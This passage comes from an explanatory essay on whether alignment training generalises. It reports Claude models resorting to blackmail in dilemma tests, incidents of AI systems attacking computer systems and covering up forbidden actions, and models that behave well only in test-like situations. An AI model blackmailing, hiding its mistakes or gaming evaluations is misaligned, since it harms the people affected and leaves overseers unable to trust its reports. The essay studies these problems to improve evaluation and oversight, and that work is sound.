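In the last row's training data, the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. This data is much less like the tests, but it worked as well as the largest set of test-like dilemmas with about 1/28 of the text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewriting, the trained model still made the wrong choice 19% of the time.

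The more important comparison is on a separate, automated audit of many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour on the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Anthropic's released models show the same difference. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the experiments with Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

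Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like cases risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common in general. After such training, a model is about equally likely to score well whether it has learned to behave well or has only learned what to do in stories about affairs and shutdowns. A good score is therefore much weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was before the training.

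They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large, carefully made set reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of this material was aimed at blackmail. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to behave better, which suggests they hadn't just learned to recite it. Still, the models, even Claude Opus 4.5, answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

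All of this evidence comes from outputs, so it shows that examples with reasons carry over further than examples without them, but not that the reasons guide the model's decisions. The reasons are only the explanations in the answers, because the researchers had switched off the longer reasoning Claude can write before answering. Kutasov and colleagues say their tests cover a limited set of failures and can't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

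However, training aimed at particular tests can also improve a model's behaviour outside them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, as measured by public tests. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents had to improve scores on several tests at once while largely preserving the model's other abilities, which may have made narrow fixes less successful. Researchers also already knew how to measure these failures.

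In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic needs to look inside its models partly to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. He also described recent incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. After such an incident, investigators need to know why the model acted as it did. If they know only that its answer was wrong, they can train it to give a better one in the same situation, but they can't tell whether the training has removed the cause.

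### An invoice and a promise

Suppose a company wants a model to read the total off each of the 2,000 invoices it receives every month. A clerk checks 300 of the model's answers, chosen at random, and finds no mistakes. With 95% confidence, the error rate is below about 1%, or fewer than about 20 wrong totals a month. If each wrong total costs £40 to correct, the mistakes will cost at most about £800 a month, and the company can compare that with what it would save by using the model.

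The model may be using a shortcut, such as copying the last number on the page. As long as every supplier prints the total there, the company loses nothing by not knowing. The shortcut will fail when a new supplier prints a phone number at the bottom, so the clerk should check the first few invoices from each new supplier and keep sampling the others. The company doesn't need to ask the model for its rule or look at its weights. If a program can add up the items on each invoice and compare the result with the model's answer, the model's method matters even less, provided the check is sound, unlike the one that accepted a list of trains in place of a rule.

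Now suppose the company also wants the model to pay the invoices, and the developer promises that the model will never hide a mistake, even in situations nobody has tested. The model might report all its mistakes, or it might report them only in situations that resemble its training. The developer can't tell which by running more tests that resemble the training. It needs to test the model in other kinds of situations, which it must not have used to train the model or to choose between training methods.

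Suppose the developer tries 20 such kinds of situation, and the model reports its mistake in every one. If a model with the narrow rule would fail in 30% of such kinds and a model with the general rule in 1%, the result favours the general rule by about 1,000 to 1. If the narrow rule would fail in only 5%, the result favours the general rule by little more than 2 to 1. Repeating each situation 500 times would give a better estimate for those 20 kinds but would add no new ones. The developer can't draw a random sample of situations that haven't happened yet, and even 20 successes in a random sample would be compatible with failure in up to 14% of the kinds that will arise.

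A promise this broad therefore needs evidence about why the model reports its mistakes. Researchers could look for signs that it internally classes the 20 situations as tests, then suppress those signs and see whether it still reports its mistakes. If it stops, the good results mostly showed how it behaves in tests. If it continues, the promise becomes more credible, although today's tools aren't reliable enough to settle the question alone. Until there is better evidence, the company should rely on precautions that work whichever rule the model follows, such as a limit on each payment, a log that the model can't change and a person who approves any payment to a new account.
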